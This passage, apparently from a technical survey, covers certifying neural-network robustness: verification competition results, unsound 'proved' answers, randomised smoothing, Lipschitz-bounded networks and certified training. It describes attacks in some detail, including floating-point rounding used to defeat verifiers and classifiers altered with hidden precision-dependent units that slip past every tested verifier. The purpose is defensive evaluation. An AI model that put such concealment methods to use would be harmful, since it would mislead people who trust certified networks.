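| 9. SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above and solved 94% of the problems. SuperSimple does no splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops if the bound is still negative. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Not all of the difference is due to splitting, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and had no results in several groups. In one group of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121, so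 the simple methods are enough for some networks.

Vibecheck came second, three percentage points behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Bak also co-wrote the competition report. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its makers think may be new. It had no penalised answers and beat tools that research groups had developed over several years.

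A network's size doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the image network with 138 million parameters, but solved only 38 of 60 problems in a group with much smaller networks, because the organisers had deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN could not finish in 1,000 seconds. For a group of traffic sign classifiers, three tools found counterexamples, but none proved any property.

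### When "proved" is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network and looking at the output. A "proved" answer has no such test, and the competition accepts it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool that is never contradicted could still use an unsound method. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. According to its own description, its "proved" answers are high-confidence but unsound, and the competition credited it with 204 of them.

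Penalised answers are an imperfect measure of false proofs because they also include missing counterexamples and ones that failed the check. Agate, a new tool that finished last, had 955 penalised answers. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out.

In 2026 the organisers made the check on counterexamples stricter. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance in the conditions, so a counterexample slightly outside the box could count as valid. One tool could then correctly prove a property that another "refuted", and both answers would be valid under the rules. The input must now lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the organisers don't penalise the tool, but they also don't use its answer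 to penalise another tool's proof.

This check cannot settle the results for the small image transformers mentioned in the previous section. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the group. The winner reported 123, and nobody found a counterexample. Because scores were scaled to ACT's total, this group accounts for about two-thirds of the points that the winner dropped overall. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that another tool, Marabou, reported 100% on a transformer group in 2023, again with no counterexamples from anyone, and that its answers were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT also had ten penalised answers in other groups. Without a counterexample or a proof that others can inspect, it is unclear whether its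 200 results are correct.

Zhou and colleagues built networks for which the right answer is known in advance. For each selected input, they chose a point near the edge of the box and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network robust around that point. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why attacks missed them.

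Any "proved" for one of these problems must be false. With splitting on ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave 10 such answers, and the 2023 version of Marabou gave 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could process the transformers. The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library they both used, auto_LiRPA. It assumed that the windows in an averaging layer never overlap or leave gaps, and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed this bug, but it still weakens the common argument that a result can be trusted when several verifiers agree, because verifiers that share code can have the same bugs.

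The competition has since adopted these tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every problem in the group had a counterexample that year, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes true properties. Vibecheck solved 53 of the 60 problems without a penalty, while α,β-CROWN solved 59 and received its only penalty of the competition. Passing these tests doesn't show that a verifier is sound, since it may have a bug involving a type of layer that the test networks lack.

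### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves results about a version of the network that uses exact arithmetic, rather than the version people run. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format gives 1.

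Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to construct counterexamples against MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so that the smallest margin in the box was almost zero. They then took the point with that margin and made random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding changed the network's decision. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, across two image collections and five ways of running the network. CROWN was harder to attack. It certified 29 of 32 original images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify borderline cases. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to construct a counterexample against it.

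An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. Szász and colleagues gave a digit classifier an extra unit that sums numbers like those above. The unit's output depends on the machine's precision or the order in which it adds, and can activate a hidden part of the network. One altered classifier got 98.11% of test images right when a GPU processed them ten at a time, and 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one at a time. The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on altered networks. All ten missed the change that depended on precision and the hardest of three changes that depended on order, though none of the tested machines triggered that last one. Having the verifier calculate exactly doesn't help against this attack, because the fault lies in the difference between the exact network and the one in use.

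*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the most useful measurements of how much this matters for a network that its owner trained in the ordinary way. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of its own correctness. It multiplies the radius by a limit on the network's sensitivity and compares the result with the margin. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the radii people actually use, he searched for images that would refute the test images' certificates and found none.

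Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the certifier did not detect the alteration and certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In floating-point arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. He refuted 24 of these certificates, while the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points. For a classifier of small photographs altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

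So rounding is a minor concern for a defender who trained the network and uses it at ordinary radii, but a serious one for a defender who trusts someone else's network because it has a certificate. The threat model should specify whether the attacker can supply the weights.

Some simple remedies for rounding error fail. One is to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard point out that this guarantees nothing, since an attacker can enlarge the rounding error at will. Another is to apply ordinary program verifiers to the code that runs the network, rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that these tools scale poorly to large networks and that earlier work found they gave many wrong answers in some settings.

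Bounding the rounding error directly is more promising. Murray calculates how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the perturbation set, and requires the margin to cover this difference as well. His method rejects every certificate he had refuted and takes milliseconds per input. It loses few certificates except on the classifier of small photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. The method assumes that the machine follows standard rounding rules, and it currently covers only fairly simple networks. Szász and colleagues expect any workable solution to need strong assumptions of this kind, because allowing for every possible order of additions appears computationally hard.

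### Proofs that a second program can check

Another response to faulty verifiers is to require them to write out their proofs, which a separate, much simpler program then checks. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its slopes or which units to split, so a bug in the code that makes those choices can't produce a false "proved" that passes the check.

For the example network at ε = 0.45, such a proof would contain the split on the sign of x₁ − x₃ and the two lower bounds, 0.1 and 0.6. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover the whole box, that the expression for the margin is correct in each, and that both bounds follow. For a real network, the proof lists every split and, for each final case, the lines and weights that make its bound positive. Checking it requires only arithmetic and no searching, but the proof can be very long because its length grows with the number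 of cases.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing verifiers of this type each rely on one particular base verifier, so they cannot check tools that other developers built independently. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Requiring proofs would settle disputes like the one over ACT's 200 transformer results, and would deny credit to a sampling tool that produces no proof.

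A checked proof applies only to the network the checker was given, under the arithmetic the checker assumes. To cover a deployed network, the proof would have to include a bound on rounding like Murray's. Murray proved the theory behind his method in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, but he ran his experiments with a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. A mistake in translating the theory into Python could therefore produce a false certificate.

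## Certificates from random noise and from limited sensitivity

Bound propagation follows a whole set of inputs through every layer, and for a large network its bounds can be too loose or the splitting too slow. Two other methods don't need to track this set. *Randomised smoothing* runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and calculates a certified radius from the votes. A *Lipschitz-bounded network* has scores that cannot change faster than a known rate, so the radius can be calculated directly from its margin. Both methods work mainly in L2.

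### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base network, and produces a *smoothed classifier* g. For an input x, g returns the class that f chooses most often when every feature of x receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

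R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number falls below its mean plus z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In an image with 150,528 features, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 size of 194.

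The example network returns A exactly when x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ both exceed 0.5. With σ = 0.5, about 91% of the noisy copies of (1, 1, 0.5) meet both conditions, so pA ≈ 0.91. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives about 0.67.

This certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. With σ = 3, only about 46% of the noisy copies fall in class A, so g returns B at an input where f returns A. A defender who relies on the certificate must therefore use g's decisions.

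### Why the formula holds

For two classes and an attacker who shifts x by δ, the proof assumes only that f assigns class A to a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues look for the worst such f, the one that leaves class A with the smallest share after the shift. This f assigns B to points that are common around x + δ but rare around x. How much more common a point is around x + δ depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side.

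If class A receives a share pA of the noisy copies around x, this boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker's shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by the length of δ. As long as the centre stays on class A's side, more than half of the noisy copies still fall in class A, so the decision is safe for every δ shorter than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two classes, the same argument gives the lowest possible share for the winner after the shift and the highest possible share for the runner-up. These two shares are equal when δ has length R.

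No method can certify an L2 radius larger than R from pA and pB alone, because for any longer shift, some f with the same vote shares would change the smoothed classifier's decision. If f classifies inputs by a single weighted sum, the smoothed classifier is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the practical procedure estimates it from samples.

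1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a larger, fresh set of noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a probability α of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies in the second step and α = 0.001, so the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% for each input. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even this rate rules out smoothing where security depends on every certificate, and that a lower rate needs many more samples.

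The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n copies vote for the same class, the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. No input can get a larger certificate, even if f returns the same class everywhere. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Lowering the error rate requires far fewer extra samples than increasing the radius. With the same 100,000 votes, reducing α to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, which weakens the objection of Hu and colleagues.

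The number of runs is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card released in 2018. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also try to force abstentions.

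*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these runs by treating the network as approximately linear near x and calculating how noise would spread through it. This method was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. But its statistical bound covers only the sampling from this approximation, so a certificate for the real network also requires a limit on the approximation's error.

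### Base networks that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy inputs correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on images with this much noise, so its votes are spread across classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base networks on noisy images.

Raising σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, but 12% had certificates at radius 3. For scale, an L2 change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full range from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each.

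Later researchers put a denoiser in front of the base network. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the network together count as the base network. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, works well as the denoiser and allows the use of a classifier trained on clean images. But the denoiser can estimate the noise incorrectly and produce an image that the classifier mislabels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the worst such errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, compared with 68% and 59% for a classifier trained on randomly chosen noise. They tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five percentage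 points and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### The limit for L∞

Smoothing is much weaker against an attacker who can change every feature slightly. By the conversion rule given earlier, an L2 radius of R covers an L∞ change of only R/√d. Covering a change of eight brightness steps in each of 150,528 features requires an R of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, R can be at most 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 3.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

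Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each feature. It proves that for p above 2, the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for L∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if noise gives an L∞ guarantee for every base network, its variance must grow in proportion to d in almost every pixel, so the noise eventually obscures the image.

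Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a larger image of the same scene tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If doubling the height and width allows σ to double, the L2 radius doubles as well. But √d also doubles, so the L∞ radius stays the same.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states this limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct vote. A method that measures more about the base network could do better, but an existing method that computes many more statistics is about 100 times slower.

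### Cheaper proxies with a weaker guarantee

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a simple test. They add noise to the input once, run the network and approve the decision if the predicted class scores above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs of the kind they expect in use. They then pick the lowest threshold at which the test seldom approves inputs that failed the full certificate. Since an attacker can raise the chance of approval, they set a stricter target for these clean inputs than the error rate they want to guarantee. For a guaranteed rate of 5%, a radius of r and noise of σ, the target is

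Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calculation counts the future input as one possible failure, so a target of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration inputs even if none of them fails. With at most 500 inputs, the basic method cannot certify anything at radius 0.75, but a variant that takes thousands of noisy samples of each calibration input can.

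The resulting guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average. Over future inputs, calibration sets and random noise, at most 5% of inputs are ones where an attack within the radius changes the decision and the test still approves it. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for each input separately. The weaker guarantee has several consequences for a defender:

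- For a particular input or class, the error rate can be well above 5%.
- The 5% is a share of all inputs. If the test approves 56% of them, as many as 9% of the approvals could be wrong.
- A single calibration set can be unlucky. In one test with a nominal limit of 5%, the measured rate was 5.79%.
- The clean inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. An attacker who submits only images from a class where the test does badly is outside the guarantee.

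An approval therefore does not certify an individual input in the sense of proving that it is robust. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the test to audit large datasets, monitor systems or decide which inputs need the full procedure.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing gave correct, certified decisions for 56.1% of images, and the test gave correct, approved decisions for 48.5%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 47.6% and 28.0%. The test takes one run of the network and finding the smoothed classifier's decision takes another 50, for a total of 51 runs instead of 2,000. Running the full certificate whenever the test rejects an input raises the share of approved inputs at radius 0.14 from 56% to 72%, at an average of 829 runs. The guarantee remains marginal because some approvals still come from the test.

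### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Smoothing works by limiting sensitivity. If p(x) is the probability of a class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 change in x, for any base network. Brau and colleagues show that the smoothing radius follows from this limit. If the sensitivity of a network's own scores has a known limit, the network can be certified without noise or votes.

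A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by a distance t never changes its output by more than L × t. If this holds in L2 for a network's list of class scores, the decision at x cannot change within an L2 radius of

margin / (L√2)

The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores. When the list of scores moves by a distance s, one score can fall by s/√2 while the other rises by s/√2, which reduces the margin by s√2. Calculating the certificate takes one run of the network.

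A large margin alone is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

A simple upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. The constant of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and the constant of ReLU is 1. The product is usually far larger than L because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom stretched most by the next.

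The example network's formula gives the margin directly, so the certificate is the margin divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant, with no factor of √2.

- The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₃. It stretches a change by at most √3, when both outputs rise equally.
- The last step subtracts the second output from the first. It stretches a change by at most √2, when one output rises as much as the other falls.

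The product is √6 ≈ 2.45, and the margin at (1, 1, 0.5) is 1, so the certificate is 0.41. But equal rises cancel in the subtraction, so no change to the input produces both stretches at once. The true constant is √2, which gives 0.707, the exact L2 radius found earlier. Such errors multiply in a deep network, so an overestimate of 20% per layer makes the bound 38 times too large after 20 layers.

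### Building the limit into the network

Developers avoid the problem by making each layer's constant 1, usually with orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every change, so little is lost when the constants are multiplied. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce this limit during training.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty that grows as a weight matrix departs from orthogonality. It is easy to add to ordinary training, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the limit of 1 is not strictly enforced.

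With *parameterisation*, training adjusts unrestricted numbers θ, and a fixed formula converts them into permitted weights. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. The conversion adds computation to every training step, although many methods can store the finished weights for later use.

*Manifold optimisation* starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training step so that they stay orthogonal. Hu and colleagues use this approach in LipNeXt. Because the steps are small, they can approximate the matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, with a few multiplications. They correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also replace the usual image filters with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions. They proved that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only filters that preserve all distances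 among those that act on one channel and wrap around at the image's edges. These choices let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

A network with known sensitivity still gets tiny certificates if its margins are tiny, so training also has to raise the margins. One method penalises every training example whose margin is below L√2 × ε, the amount needed for a certificate at radius ε. Another adds an artificial class whose score is the best rival's score plus L√2 × ε. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the decision has a certificate at ε, so ordinary training for accuracy also trains for certificates. Newer versions stop rewarding margins that are already large enough, which leaves more of the network's capacity for difficult examples.

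More data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set, which implies that further gains require increasingly large amounts of data.

The method restricts which layers a network can use. Standard attention, the central component of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input together.

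Mistakes in calculating L can also invalidate the certificates. The power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest stretch, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that used flaws in one method's reference code to certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although many adversarial examples lay within that radius. They add that LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its certificates depend on the arithmetic of the whole process.

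### Current results

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks do, but it needs thousands of times as many network runs. The table gives the share of test images whose decisions are correct and certified. The proxy row instead gives the share whose decisions are correct and approved.

| Method | Source | Runs per image | L2 radius 0.14 | L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
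| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Hu and colleagues | 1 | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Proxy for smoothing | Zargarbashi and colleagues | 51 | 48.5% | not reported |
| Smoothing, trained on noise | Zargarbashi and colleagues | 2,000 | 56.1% | not reported |
| Smoothing, trained on noise | Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | not reported | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | not reported | 64% |

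The two LipNeXt figures come from separate networks, each trained for one radius. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the previous best Lipschitz result at radius 1 was 14.2%, so Lipschitz methods have improved considerably. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point at either radius, which suggests that increasing size alone will not match smoothing's results soon.

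The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where the images are smaller. With generated training images, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. The denoising method of Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% at the larger radius of 0.5, but classified only 75.2% of images correctly without an attack.

### Choosing between the methods

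Lipschitz methods are rarely an option for a network already in use because they require a special design and new training. Smoothing can be applied to almost any network, and its runs are easy to spread across many processors. Bound propagation suits L∞ attackers best, but at scale it usually gives useful results only for networks with special training.

| | Bound propagation | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
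|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Mainly L∞; other sets possible | L2 with Gaussian noise; weak for L∞ in high dimension | Mainly L2 |
| Guarantee | Certain, apart from bugs and rounding | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% per input, for the smoothed classifier | Certain, apart from bugs and rounding |
| Cost per input | About two runs for intervals; minutes or more with splitting | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs | One run |
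| Permitted architecture | Layers for which the verifier has bounding rules | Any, but it must tolerate noise | Layers with a known, small constant; no standard attention |

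## Measuring robustness as the attacker grows stronger

A certificate covers one input at one radius. Defenders usually face attackers with different budgets and need to know how a network's performance falls as the budget grows. They can measure this by certifying many inputs at many radii.

### The curve of certified accuracy

The curve of certified accuracy against the radius ε starts at the network's ordinary accuracy, because an attacker with ε = 0 can't change the input. The true curve can't rise as ε grows, because a decision that is stable in a large ball is also stable in every smaller ball around the same input.

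Take four test inputs for the example network, with L∞ changes.

| Input | True class | Network's class | Decision stable at radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.5) | A | A | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.5, 1) | A | A | 0.3 |
| (0, 0.1, 1) | B | B | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | B | A | not counted, because the decision is wrong |

The curve starts at 75%, then falls to 50% at 0.2, 25% at 0.3 and zero at 0.5. These radii are exact, but a verifier that used only interval bounds would certify the first input at radii below 0.25 instead of 0.5, so its curve would fall at a smaller radius. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

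Two curves can also cross, so which classifier is better can depend on how strong the attacker is. Of the smoothed ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested, the one with σ = 0.25 does better at small radii than the one with σ = 1. But with 100,000 votes it can't certify any image beyond radius 3.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.95, while the one with σ = 1 still certifies some images at radius 3.

Even a full curve only shows averages over test inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that 90% accuracy under attack at 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. To find such inputs, they mislabelled 1% of a network's training images, choosing ones that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, and then trained the network adversarially. For 91% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned,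 a change of at most 8/255 restored the original label. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 37% of correctly classified images. The mislabelled images were chosen to be hard cases, so the 91% doesn't describe normal use, but it shows how much less robust than average some inputs can be.

### Finding the largest radius for one input

Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks give a radius for each input directly. A verifier only answers questions about a radius that the user supplies, so finding the largest certifiable one takes a search. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier could do this by bisection:

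1. Start with a radius known to be safe, such as 0, and a larger one with a known counterexample.
2. Query the verifier at the midpoint.
3. If it returns "proved", the midpoint becomes the new safe radius. If it returns a counterexample, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit.
4. Repeat until the two radii are close enough.

Each query halves the remaining range. For the example network at (1, 1, 0.5), a search between 0 and 0.7 tests the radii 0.35 (proved safe), 0.525 (counterexample), 0.4375 (proved), 0.481 (proved) and 0.503 (counterexample). After five queries, the largest safe radius lies between 0.481 and 0.503, and the exact answer is 0.5.

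For a real network, some queries return "unknown". This is most likely near the radius where the decision changes, because the smallest margin there is close to zero and only very tight bounds can determine its sign. The search may then end with a wide gap between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

Verification is also slow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) verified ten networks trained with one method on small photographs, at a single radius. Verification took an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 131 hours for each network's 10,000 test images. Repeating this for every step of a bisection would take weeks, so researchers usually test such networks at only one radius.

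### Bounds from proofs and from attacks

*Robust accuracy* at radius ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose decisions really are stable at ε, whether or not anyone can prove it. A certificate shows that an input belongs in this share, and a successful attack shows that it doesn't. A failed attack settles nothing. It follows that

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

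For a given network, better verifiers can only raise the lower bound on robust accuracy, and better attacks can only reduce the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share of inputs that verifiers haven't proved robust and attacks haven't broken. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, a software library for training certifiable networks, reports both bounds alongside ordinary accuracy.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends partly on the effort put into verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published network for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. CROWN, without splitting into cases, certified 50.1% of test images, while the network classified 68.8% correctly under attack. The network's original developers had used branch and bound and reported a certified accuracy of 63.2%. Allowing for small differences between training runs, CROWN's loose bounds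 accounted for most of the 18.7-point gap.

### What timeouts leave open

The report on VNN-COMP 2026 gives results for six image classifiers that are hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe two versions of a seven-layer network, CNN-7 and a wider one, trained separately for each radius. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

If every timeout is a correctly classified image, adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The competition report doesn't say that they are, but the usual definition of the robustness property implies it. Kaulen and colleagues define the property as requiring every input in the ball to receive the *true* class. A misclassified image violates this even unchanged, so a single run of the network gives a counterexample and the verifier should not time out. If a few misclassified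 images timed out anyway, the ranges below would be slightly too wide.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
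| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than CNN-7's, but only because 7.75 points more of its images timed out, which outweighs its lead of 1.83 points in standard accuracy. The share of all test images that the network classified correctly and the verifier then refuted with a counterexample is nearly the same, 10.92% for CNN-7 and 10.76% for the wider network. If more than about 74% of the images that timed out for each network are in fact stable, the wider network is more robust.

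Nobody knows what that share is. Kaulen and colleagues found that longer time limits raise certified accuracy, so some images that time out can be proved robust with more time. But the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench show that an image can survive strong attacks without being robust. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that short time limits may favour smaller networks. The table therefore doesn't show which network is better at 2/255, and ranking the networks by certified accuracy alone would partly measure how easy they are to verify.

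At 8/255, very little remains undecided. The two ranges overlap slightly, and the 0.9-point difference in certified accuracy is not much larger than the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points when they retrained networks with different random seeds.

### Training for a chosen attacker

Developers trained all six networks with *certified training*, in which they choose an attacker's radius in advance and train the network to be provably stable within it. Ordinary training reduces a *loss*, a number that is high when the correct class scores badly. With two classes, the usual loss for an input whose true class leads by a margin m is

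loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

At (1, 1, 0.5) the example network has a margin of 1 in favour of class A, so if A is correct, the loss is 0.31. Certified training computes the loss from a worst-case margin instead. At ε = 0.4, interval bounds guarantee only a margin of −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this *interval loss*, which makes the decision more stable and tightens the interval bounds.

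Interval loss is pessimistic. The smallest margin in this ball is actually 0.2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.60, so training keeps correcting heavily for an input that is already safe. This limits what the network can learn about the images. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because it uses the worst input that an attack finds, which may not be the worst one in the ball.

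MTL-IBP, the method behind the six networks, combines the two losses:

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.1 × 1.04 + 0.9 × 0.60 ≈ 0.64. Raising α makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate on unaltered images. SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds over a small box around the worst input that an attack finds, rather than over the whole ball. Neither loss is a true bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier computes them later on the trained network.

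Training a network to withstand a stronger attacker lowers its accuracy even on unaltered images. CNN-7 classified 83.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for a radius of 2/255, but only 57.2% when trained for 8/255. Developers also have to choose between higher standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy at a single radius. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, a network trained with interval loss had about one point more certified accuracy than a SABR network (35.4% against 34.3%), but five points less standard accuracy (51.0% against 56.1%).

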